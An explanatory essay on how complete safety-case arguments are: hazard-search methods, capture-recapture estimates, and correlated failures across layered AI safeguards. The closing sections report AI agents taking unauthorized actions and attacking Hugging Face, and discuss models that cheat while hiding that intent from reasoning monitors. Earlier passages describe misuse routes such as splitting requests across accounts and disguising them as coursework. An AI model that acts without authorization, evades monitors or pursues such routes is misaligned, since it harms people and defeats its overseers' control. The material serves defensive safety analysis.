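Software can also write the argument. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a tool that decides how to arrange safety functions on a multicore computer, then generates a GSN argument about the result. The user chooses a fault model, which specifies whether the design has to withstand random hardware faults, systematic faults such as a flaw in one type of core, or both.

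The fault model affects where programs can run. In a common safety pattern, one program computes a result and another checks it. If both run on the same core, a hardware failure there can disable both, so the checker protects only against systematic faults. A separate verifier checks such facts and logs each result. It shares no code with the part of SafeDSE that chooses the design.

Every leaf of a generated argument must either cite a check that passed or be marked, with a stated reason, as an undeveloped goal, which is GSN's term for a claim that nobody has yet supported. If a safety pattern addresses a fault outside the chosen fault model, SafeDSE includes the corresponding goal and marks it undeveloped. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki report statistics for three arguments, none of which contains an undeveloped goal, because none of the chosen designs needed one.

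These arguments often leave other goals undeveloped, such as whether shared inputs could make two copies fail together and whether a checking method detects the relevant faults. In these arguments, 16 of 31, 19 of 39 and 33 of 53 leaves cite passed checks. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki point out that these shares measure how much the arrangement of programs can establish, not whether the argument is adequate.

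The rule about leaves keeps an empty leaf from looking supported, but it cannot reveal a missing leaf. SafeDSE takes its safety patterns from a catalogue. When a design used a pattern that was missing from the catalogue, an early version of SafeDSE still produced an argument that passed the tool's own audit. The argument attributed the protection to the development process alone. The current version stops with an error if an entry is missing.

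Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki also tested the verifier by corrupting 421 correct designs so that each broke one requirement. The first version accepted 230 of them, and SafeDSE generated a safety argument for each of those. That version took values such as running times and costs from the design it was checking. The current version recomputes them and rejects all 421. However, the test covered 15 kinds of corruption, and the developers improved the verifier after seeing which corruptions it missed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the verifier would catch other kinds.

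*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to divide the claim that an AI agent completed a task into subclaims, and to keep dividing them until each is narrow enough to judge. A model then assigns a probability to each final subclaim, and the program multiplies these to estimate the probability that the agent succeeded. The estimate is based on a record of what the agent did.

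The method assumes that a parent claim is equivalent to all its subclaims together. This assumption is stronger than completeness, because every subclaim must also be necessary. If the leaves are otherwise accurate and independent, a missing subclaim makes the final estimate too high and an unnecessary one makes it too low.

The prompt instructs the model to produce subclaims that are individually necessary and collectively sufficient, but nothing verifies this equivalence when the method runs. The program uses whatever subclaims the model returns, though it does check that each confidence score is a whole number from 0 to 100.

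King and colleagues tested the assumption afterwards on 300 sampled graphs, using three language models as judges, two of which had built the graphs. For GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs on a set of software repair tasks, the judges found the subclaims sufficient in 92% to 99% of checks, averaged over graphs. For graphs by the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, the range was 67% to 82%. The judges disagreed more about whether a reworded claim meant the same as the original. For the GPT-5.6 Sol graphs on the same tasks, one judge accepted 41% of the rewordings and another 75%.

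The method still gave better-calibrated estimates than asking a model directly for its confidence. King and colleagues conclude that useful estimates do not require perfect decompositions. Qwen's estimates were better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol's on all three benchmarks, even though the judges found its decompositions less faithful. Each model also scored the leaves of its own graphs, so the decompositions alone may not explain the difference. Even so, the result means that accurate overall estimates are poor evidence that the lists of subclaims are complete.

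### A branch for everything else

An author can make any list exhaustive by adding a catch-all entry. For the control system, the list becomes H1, H2, H3 and "every other hazard". The side-claim is now trivially true, because every hazard is either one of the three or it isn't. But the author has learned nothing about the system and has to support a new subclaim that all other hazards together pose an acceptable risk. The fault trees for H2 and H3 don't provide evidence for that subclaim.

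If nobody can support the new subclaim, the author should mark it undeveloped, as SafeDSE does with faults outside its fault model. A reviewer can then see how much of the parent claim lacks support. A record of a diligent search is no better as evidence for the new subclaim than it was for the original side-claim.

Some evidence does apply to all the unlisted hazards together. An operating record, for example, includes accidents whatever their cause. Suppose similar control systems have run for a combined 3,000 years without an accident from an unlisted hazard. If such accidents happened once in a thousand years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5%. Provided the systems really are similar, the record therefore supports a limit of roughly one in a thousand per year on all the unlisted hazards together, but not a limit of one in a million.

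A limit on the possible harm can also cover causes that nobody has listed. If the pump draws from a 200-litre supply that nothing refills, no fault in the pump or its controls can spill more than that. An inability argument for an AI model has the same advantage. A developer who can show that the model can't write working attack code doesn't need to list the ways users might ask for it. But the developer must then show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out whatever the model can do.

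## How complete lists of hazards and threats are in practice

For most systems, an author can neither prove that a list of hazards is complete nor limit the harm from whatever it omits. The side-claim then depends on how well people searched for hazards. Analysts have several search methods, and a few experiments have measured how much people find with them.

### How analysts search

The simplest ways to list hazards are to read accident records and to ask experts what could go wrong. Accident records leave out anything that hasn't happened yet, and experts think most readily of problems they have seen. Other methods give analysts prompts to help them think of problems they haven't seen.

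In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team pairs each quantity in a process, such as flow or temperature, with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team asks what could make the liquid run backwards and what would happen if it did. The Structured What If Technique (SWIFT) is a faster brainstorm with similar prompts.

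Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a procedure. Analysts write down how each one can fail and what would follow. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes how they then score each failure for occurrence, severity and detectability, multiply the scores, and treat results above a cut-off as high-risk.

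For deliberate attacks, an analyst can draw an attack tree, which resembles a fault tree but starts from an attacker's goal. If the goal is to get a weapon recipe from the hosted model, the branches might be tricking the model, stealing a copy of it and bribing an employee. Each branch divides into the steps it requires. The analyst can't tell from the tree whether a branch is missing.

Microsoft's STRIDE method gives more guidance. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and stores, then checks each element against whichever of six threat categories apply to it: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. A catalogue of 12 threat trees lists specific threats within the categories.

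### One tank, two lists

Consider the tank from the fault tree example, with its pump, sensor, controller and backup relay. An analyst could apply FMEA to the four parts or apply guide words to the flow through the pipe:

| Problem | FMEA on the parts | Guide words on the flow |
|---|---|---|
| The tank overflows | Sensor fails to report a full tank | "More flow" |
| The tank stays empty | Pump does not start | "No flow" |
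| The backup is dead but the controller still works | Relay fails | not found |
| Water siphons back when the pump stops | not found | "Reverse flow" |
| Someone connects the wrong liquid | not found | "Other than" the intended flow |

A dead relay doesn't change the flow while the controller works, so the guide words give the analyst no reason to mention it. Siphoning can happen with every part working, so an analyst who only asks how parts fail will probably miss it. Neither list includes rain falling into the tank, because rain involves neither the four parts nor the pipe. Combining the lists would fill the gaps in the table but would not add rain.

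### Two workshops on one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, made this kind of comparison on a real service, a set of London clinics where pharmacists manage patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and gave both the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinics' tasks. One group used SWIFT for two hours, and the other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch.

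The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. Of the SWIFT group's 61 risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA group's list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. For example, the FMEA group didn't list staff failing to enter an appointment in the administration system, and the SWIFT group didn't list staff failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose.

The lists overlapped no better on the serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording a wrong dose, had no match at all.

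The groups differed in people and in time as well as in method, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the disagreement. A difference in people may be enough to cause it. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and found few risks in common.

Potts and colleagues also checked both lists against other evidence, including investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. The investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem. Both lists largely omitted this problem because the task diagram showed only what the service itself controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood samples. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified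 the most serious hazards.

Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, but few analysts seem to do so in radiotherapy. The systematic review found that 49 of 62 studies in that field used only one method.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same technique, capture-recapture, works on two lists of hazards. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's hazards. If A's hazards are no easier for B to find than any others, B found about half of all the hazards there are, so its 30 are half of about 60:

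- total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so they both missed about 10.

This simple formula can mislead when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate of the number missed for cases where both teams look for everything:

- missed ≈ (found only by A + 1) × (found only by B + 1) / found by both = (21 × 11) / 20 ≈ 12

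The standard deviation is about 6, so the true number could easily be 5 or 18. The estimate is more precise when the lists overlap heavily. In a medical literature search that Webster and Kemp analyse, one person found 177 papers and another found 265. Both lists included the same 171 papers, which suggests that together they missed about four.

For the warfarin clinics, Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the workshops had found about 110. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. The same formula gives a total of about 260 if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count in full.

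Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of a system's 50 easy hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of its 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 45 hazards, and 32 to 33 of them appear on both lists. The simple formula then gives a total of about 62. The teams would conclude that together they had missed about five hazards, when they had missed more than 40. Nearly all the hazards on both lists are easy ones, so the overlap mostly reflects how good the teams are at finding easy hazards. Hazards that neither team could find, such as those outside a shared diagram, don't affect the calculation.

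Webster and Kemp warn about this problem but argue that a lower bound on the number missed is better than no estimate. However, the estimate will be too high if one team looks mainly at parts and the other at flows, because their lists will overlap less than chance would predict.

### What students find with STPA and STRIDE

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. Three groups, 21 students in total, listed safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time.

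Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report average recall of 44% for STPA, 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees, measured against all the requirements that the three methods produced. These figures add up to 100%, but the total would be higher if the methods had found any requirements in common and the researchers had merged the duplicates. The figures are therefore probably each method's share of all the entries, which measures the length of its list rather than how complete the list is.

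Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs, and the share of types each method covered is a better measure of its completeness. STPA covered 70% of the types that appeared, FMEA 60% and fault trees 30%. The classification came partly from Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may favour STPA. STPA also took longer, averaging 116 minutes against 94 and 88 for the other two methods.

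Both measures compare methods with each other, so a requirement that everyone missed has no effect on them. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen used a fixed standard instead. Over two years, ten teams of master's students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two security experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system and marked the teams' reports against those threats.

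The average team found 21 of the applicable threats and overlooked 39. Average recall was 36%. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version with access controls, and their average recall was 31%. The teams varied widely. One found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52.

The students had the catalogue in front of them, so they were failing at the easiest part of completeness, which is to cover everything in the model. The experiment can't show how many threats the catalogue itself lacks, because the experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in one of the trees.

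Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students. Checking every element of a team's diagram against every applicable threat would have produced 214 entries on average. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram. Teams therefore gave one example of each threat, as the method allows, and the experts marked them on that basis.

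Professionals might do better than students, but not necessarily because of training. The students had three lectures and a supervised session, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. The third-year teams also wrote more thorough security requirements after using STRIDE than before. There was no comparison group, so the teams may have improved partly because they were looking at the system a second time.

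### Language models as hazard analysts

A program can make sure that nobody skips an entry. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and STPA category. A language model must fill each blank with either an unsafe action or an explanation of why the category doesn't apply. But the model writes the lists of hazards, controllers and commands freely, so those lists can still have gaps.

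With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Nobody can tell from these counts how many are missing. Comparing the lists is also difficult. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models had only given the same controller different names. Its replacement compares the words in each entry, but its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compares meanings. An analyst who used the word-based matches for capture-recapture would greatly overestimate the number of missing hazards.

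Much of the other evidence is about whether a model's answers are right. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a test in which four leading models carried out HAZOP and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks taken from analyses by engineers and researchers. If those analyses were in the models' training data, some of that accuracy may come from memorization.

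Two experiments tested whether models could assign threats against 5G phone networks to the right STRIDE category. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models, all now superseded, was 72% accurate. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modelling. Sorting a given threat is a different task from thinking of it. A more useful measure for a side-claim would be how many real hazards a model adds to a list that people have already made.

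*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two related methods to the deployment of frontier AI. In the STPA part, a language model proposed ways that each unsafe control action could lead to a loss, and a second instance of the model grouped them. The paper reports hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address. These scenarios are good evidence that the existing lists were incomplete, but they don't show that the new list is complete.

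*The Competence Shadow* warns that an engineer who starts from a model's draft may never think outside it. Its theory describes four mechanisms by which AI output can weaken human safety reasoning, with effects that multiply together. A draft would also spoil an overlap estimate, because an engineer who has read the model's list will repeat many of its entries, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate of what both missed. It is safer for the engineer and the model to search separately and compare lists afterwards.

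### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers look for whatever the defender left out, whereas a relay doesn't fail more often because it was left off a list. Suppose there are 100 ways to get a harmful answer from the hosted model and the developer has blocked 95. If users picked a way at random, 5% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who tries them all in random order needs about 17 tries on average to find one that works. The attacker can then use it every time and tell others, so the developer's 95% coverage gives little protection from then on.

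An author can add up the probabilities of accidental hazards, but for attacks they have to consider the attacker's best option once the defence is in place, and the defence changes the options. Scandariato and colleagues point out that one threat in STRIDE's catalogue, that someone will insert themselves into a protected connection (a man-in-the-middle attack), is relevant only if the designers have protected the connection. Safeguards also add parts that need analysis. The third-year students, whose system had access controls, drew diagrams with 47 elements on average, compared with 14 in the first two years.

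In the hosted model, suspending accounts gives an attacker a reason to open several. It also lets someone get a rival suspended by sending harmful requests from the rival's account. An analyst who listed threats before the developer chose the safeguards would have had no reason to include either threat. The analyst therefore has to search for threats again after each change to the safeguards, assuming that the attacker knows about the change.

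Attackers can also learn from each refusal. With ten possible moves at each of four attempts, there are 10,000 sequences, so a list of attacks can't include them all individually. Limiting the kinds of attacker considered can make the task manageable. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider only novices with little money. Records of past attacks are of limited help because those attackers were responding to earlier defences.

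### When to stop searching

Potts and colleagues leave open how much risk analysis is enough. Their workshops ended at a set time, and nine of the ten participants thought the process needed longer. But time spent is a poor measure of whether the analysis was enough, since Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team worked and the number of correct threats it found.

Many analysts stop when they have answered every prompt. This shows that the list covers the diagram, but the diagram may leave out parts of the system. Others stop when a session turns up nothing new. This is convincing only if the last sessions involved new people and a different method, because a team that repeats the same method on the same diagram will eventually stop finding hazards even if some remain.

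Analysts using capture-recapture can stop searching when the estimated number of missing items is low enough. Webster and Kemp cite researchers who use it to decide when a literature search is complete. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes the same use in software inspections and says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, so two workshops would be too few. Shared blind spots lower the estimate, so if the analyst has matched the entries properly, a high estimate is a better reason to continue than a low one is to stop. The estimate also counts all hazards equally, although one missing hazard may matter more than ten others.

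I would put more weight on a test against evidence that the searchers haven't seen.

An analyst can set aside some incident reports before the search begins and check afterwards whether the list covers them. The two lists from the warfarin clinics would have failed this test, and the missed incidents would have shown that the edge of the task diagram was the place to look next. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A list that misses about 14% of incidents of the kind reported would still cover all 20 in a random sample about one time in twenty, and incident reports contain few rare events.

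An analyst who has done all this can say that the search was sufficient for a stated diagram and for hazards like those in the test. To claim that these are the only hazards, the analyst would also need a reason to think that nothing important lies outside the diagram. With attackers, the analyst needs to search again to support even the narrower claim whenever the defence changes or someone discovers a new kind of attack.

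## When the list is a list of safeguards

The search methods above produce a list of what can go wrong. AI developers more often publish a list of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. Both lists look the same in a GSN diagram, where each is a row of rectangles under one claim, but they support that claim in different ways. A list of safeguards can be long, accurate and well tested and still not cover the whole claim.

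### "Every" and "at least one"

The control system with three hazards is safe only if the developer has dealt with all of them. A harmful request to the hosted model fails if any one of the three layers stops it. In a fault tree, an analyst would connect the hazards with "or", because any of them can cause an accident, and the layers with "and", because harm requires all of them to fail.

A list of safeguards doesn't have to be complete, unlike a list of hazards, where an omission may lead the author to conclude that an unsafe system is safe. Leaving out a safeguard, such as the identity checks on new accounts, only understates the protection. But the listed safeguards do have to be sufficient, and whether they are depends on the threats they face.

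The developer of the hosted model needs to establish this:

- For every threat, at least one layer stops it.

Tests of individual layers tend to support something else:

- Every layer stops most threats.

Each safeguard can stop most threats even when the safeguards together don't stop them all. If three layers all stop the same nine out of ten threats, each layer scores 90%, but the tenth threat gets past all of them.

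An author therefore has to divide the top-level claim by threat before turning to the layers, and add a side-claim that the list of threats is complete. Under each threat, the author then has to argue that the layers are enough to stop it.

### Threats against layers for the hosted model

A table with a row for each threat and a column for each layer makes this structure visible. For the hosted model, a short version might be:

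| Threat | Refusal training | Filters | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks outright for harmful help | Works well | Work well | Works after repeated requests |
| A user passes the request off as coursework | Works less well | Work less well | Works if a filter flags the requests |
| A user splits the request among several accounts | Little effect | Little effect | Works if someone connects the accounts |
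| Someone steals the model's weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the filters or the account monitoring. The effects of refusal training remain in the stolen copy, but a thief can remove them by training the model further. None of the three layers makes the theft itself harder, so the last row would be the same even if all three worked perfectly.

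Adding layers doesn't necessarily help. The other safeguards on Clymer and colleagues' list, such as identity checks, would strengthen the first three rows but not the fourth. To protect against theft, the developer needs a different kind of safeguard, such as strict limits on who can read the files that contain the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "containment measures", which prevent a model from being stolen or escaping, from "deployment measures", which protect against misuse, as filters do. A developer who sorted the hosted model's three layers this way would see that none of them were containment measures.

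The author could instead narrow the top-level claim to people who use the hosted service. A thief doesn't use the service, so the fourth row would no longer apply and the argument would be sound for the narrower claim. A regulator would then have to make sure that another safety case covered theft.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this gap is serious. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he criticizes proposals to make a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case for a deployment unconvincing. He imagines a magic box that always knows whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. Even if a company obeyed the box, someone could steal its model, or the methods for building it, and use them without the company's safeguards. In terms of the table, the box gives perfect answers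 for some rows but doesn't cover theft. This is a good objection to a safety case limited to deployment, but not to safety cases in general, because an author can add theft to the list.

The rows also need to be narrow enough. A row such as "A user passes the request off as coursework" covers many different requests in many languages, and the filters may work well on most of them and badly on a few. An entry that is accurate for the row on average can hide a threat that no layer stops. Analysts can find such threats by dividing the row or by checking what the successful attempts in a test had in common.

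### Defence in depth

In engineering, defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards against the same harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that a developer with several layers depends less on any one of them. If one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff so they can intervene.

These different kinds of help support different claims. Suppose the hosted model gives someone the last missing step of a weapon recipe, and the monitoring team bans the account two days later. The ban may prevent the next attempt, but this user already has the recipe. Such monitoring therefore adds little support to a claim that no malicious user gets seriously harmful help. It adds more support to a claim about expected harm over a year, such as Clymer and colleagues', because it reduces how long a successful attacker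 can keep asking.

For each threat, an author should therefore count only the layers that can act before the harm is done. For a single outright request, the only such layers in the table above are refusal training and filters.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

No layer stops every attempt, so the author needs rates instead of verdicts. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful attempts, and that an attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. If the layers miss attempts independently of one another, the share that gets through is:

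- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat every layer, and that the misses are independent for the other 95%. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so its miss rate on the ordinary attempts, *q*, must satisfy:

- 0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053

The share of attempts that gets through all three layers is then:

- 0.05 + 0.95 × *q*³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

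That is fifty times the first answer, although each layer's score is unchanged. Nearly all the successful attempts come from the 5% that defeat every layer. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%, whereas if the layers failed independently, it would cut the total from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Even a small shared weakness makes a large difference. Each layer misses 10% of attempts in every row of this table:

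| Attempts that defeat every layer | Each layer's miss rate on the rest | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

If one attempt in a thousand defeats every layer, the true total is already twice the figure that independence gives.

Without information about how the misses overlap, the three scores show only that between 0% and 10% of attempts get through all the layers. The total is 0% if no attempt gets past more than one layer, and 10% if all three layers miss exactly the same attempts. An author who has tested the layers only separately can therefore claim that together they are at least as good as the best one, but needs evidence about the overlap to claim more.

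Developers can get this evidence by testing each layer on the attempts that got past the layers before it. Take 1,000 attempts:

| | Independent misses | 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the first layer | 100 | 100 |
| Get past the second | 10 | about 53 |
| Get past the third | 1 | about 50 |

In the right-hand column, the third layer stops 90% of all attempts when tested alone but only about 5% of the attempts that reach it. Multiplying the pass rates measured in sequence (10%, 53% and 95%) always gives the correct total, so a safety case that reports them doesn't need to assume that the layers are independent.

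The developer can also put attempts through all the layers together and count how many succeed. A modest test can reveal a large overlap. If 5% of attempts get through, the chance that none of 100 will is less than 1%. Supporting a figure as low as 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts without a success. The result applies only to attempts like those tested, and attackers will concentrate on whatever they find works.

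### Why layers miss the same attempts

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or condition disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. The failure of the shared sensor in the tank example is an instance of this.

The hosted model has a similar weakness. Its monitoring team looks for accounts whose requests the filters have repeatedly flagged. If the filters don't recognize a request as harmful, they neither block it nor alert the monitoring team. Against that request, the filters and the monitoring are closer to one layer than to two. The developer could reduce the dependence by having the monitoring team also sample conversations that no filter has flagged.

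Other shared conditions are harder to see on a diagram. The developer may have trained the model and the filters on the same examples of harmful requests, or built the filters from an earlier version of the same model. Everyone may also work from one written definition of serious harm, and an omission from that definition can make every safeguard based on it fail. If it leaves out some kind of weapon, for example, nobody will train the model to refuse requests about it, the filters will classify those requests as harmless, and human reviewers will close the case.

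A common way to include such causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model, in which the analyst assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta, affects all the components at once. The example in which 5% of attempts defeat every layer has a beta of 0.5, because half of each layer's 10% misses are shared. For redundant hardware, engineers often use values up to about 0.1. With a beta of 0.1, the three layers would let through 1.1% of attempts, eleven times as many as if their failures were independent. Developers of AI safeguards have no comparable data for choosing a beta, so they would have to measure the overlap for their own layers.

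Layers can also fail together without any shared part or shared event. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of this for programs that separate teams write from the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and each team is more likely to make a mistake on the hard ones. Applied to safeguards, let θ(x) be the chance that a layer built by some process misses attempt x. If two teams build their layers independently, the chance that both layers miss x is θ(x)². Averaged over all attempts, this gives:

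- share that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

An analyst who multiplies the two miss rates gets only the first term. The second term is zero only if every attempt is equally hard. In the example above, θ is 1 for 5% of attempts and about 0.053 for the rest, which gives an average of 0.10 and a variance of about 0.043. The formula then gives 0.010 + 0.043 = 0.053, which matches the 5.3% that got past two layers in the sequence test.

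In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities, and ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Keeping teams apart can prevent them from copying each other's mistakes, but they still find the same things difficult.

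Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance:

- share that both miss = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance between two layers' miss rates can be negative, in which case fewer attempts get past both layers than if their misses were independent. Suppose half the attempts are outright requests and half are disguised. Layer A misses 2% of the outright requests and 18% of the disguised ones, and layer B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of request, 0.36% of attempts get past both layers, compared with 1% if each layer missed 10% of both kinds. With two layers that both had A's weakness, 1.64% would get through. The difference is larger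 if an attacker sends only disguised requests: 0.36% would get past A and B, but 3.24% would get past two layers like A.

A developer can aim for this effect by building each layer around the failures of the others, for instance by training the output filter on harmful answers that the model failed to refuse. A difference in technology between two layers is weaker evidence that they are diverse. The formula requires that the attempts that are hard for one layer to stop differ from those that are hard for the other, and the developer can only learn whether they do by testing both layers on the same attempts.

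### What templates and company frameworks require

Defence in depth is popular enough that safety-case authors treat it as a ready-made argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives defence-in-depth arguments as an example of a pattern, a fragment of reasoning that authors can reuse in different cases. Reuse saves effort and can remind an author which subclaims to include. But the important subclaim in a layered argument is about how often the layers miss the same threats, and authors have to establish that separately for each system and its threats.

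Lee and colleagues explain why evidence about AI systems goes out of date. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers have analysed all the hazards and that the system won't change after approval. But developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and a supplier may update a model without notifying the organizations that build on it. When safeguards are layered, such an update can change which failures the layers share, as well as how each layer scores. An updated model might refuse more requests overall but fail on those that the organization's own filter also misses. The system could then be worse even though the organization sees an improvement in one layer.

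The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored what twelve AI companies promise in their published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, the part that deals with safeguards. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54% on that part.

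Under their standard, a developer sets measurable thresholds in pairs. If a model's dangerous capability reaches one threshold, the safeguards must reach the other. The developer must also justify each pair with a risk model that shows why safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance. A list of layers lacks this argument. The argument requires a stated tolerance, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one. If a framework promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, outsiders cannot check whether three layers, or ten, are enough.

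Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that adds safeguards may therefore add columns to a table like the one above without adding rows. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published lists of pathways to harm, which could supply some of the rows.

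The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. A low score is weak evidence that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but better evidence that outsiders could not tell from the framework whether they are adequate. Several companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, and nobody can assess how safeguards will overlap before knowing what they are.

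### OpenAI's alignment, containment and monitoring

OpenAI's recent safeguards deal with a different source of harm, the model itself. Its models now work for hours or days with access to tools, and some have taken actions that nobody authorized. The company has described its safeguards several times since 2025, and the descriptions show how the threats and the layers of protection have changed.

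OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with a High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to such harm. For models with a Critical capability, which could introduce "unprecedented new pathways", the company required safeguards during development as well. A model that reaches the Critical level may therefore bring threats that were not on any earlier list, so evidence that the existing layers handled every known threat would not be enough. The framework also named the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research. A model that can undermine safeguards is a possible common cause of failure for every layer it can reach.

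In 2026 OpenAI found that its list of failures was incomplete. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not captured, and they paused access. OpenAI's post about this, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Many of the existing controls judged one action at a time, but a series of actions can be unacceptable even if each one looks harmless, so checking each step does not show that the whole task is acceptable.

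OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The replays are good evidence that the company fixed the failures it knew about, but much weaker evidence about failures it had not yet seen, because every test situation came from a known failure. OpenAI restored only limited access, under continued monitoring, which is a sensible response to that uncertainty.

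The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, OpenAI described its approach as three safeguards that reinforce one another. Alignment makes harmful or unauthorized actions less likely. Security measures, which later descriptions call containment or sandboxing, limit what the model can access or affect. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that staff can respond. For a given period of training, the chance of harm is roughly the product of three numbers:

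- the chance that the model attempts something harmful
- the chance that containment fails, given such an attempt
- the chance that monitoring fails to stop it in time, given that containment has failed

The second and third numbers are conditional, like the rates in the sequence test. Multiplying scores from separate tests would again assume independence, which is doubtful here. Alignment training may eliminate the clumsy attempts first, leaving those that are harder to contain and detect. Monitoring also depends partly on what the model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI points out that a monitor can more easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that leaves this out of its reasoning. A training mistake that taught a model to cheat and hide it would weaken both alignment and monitoring.

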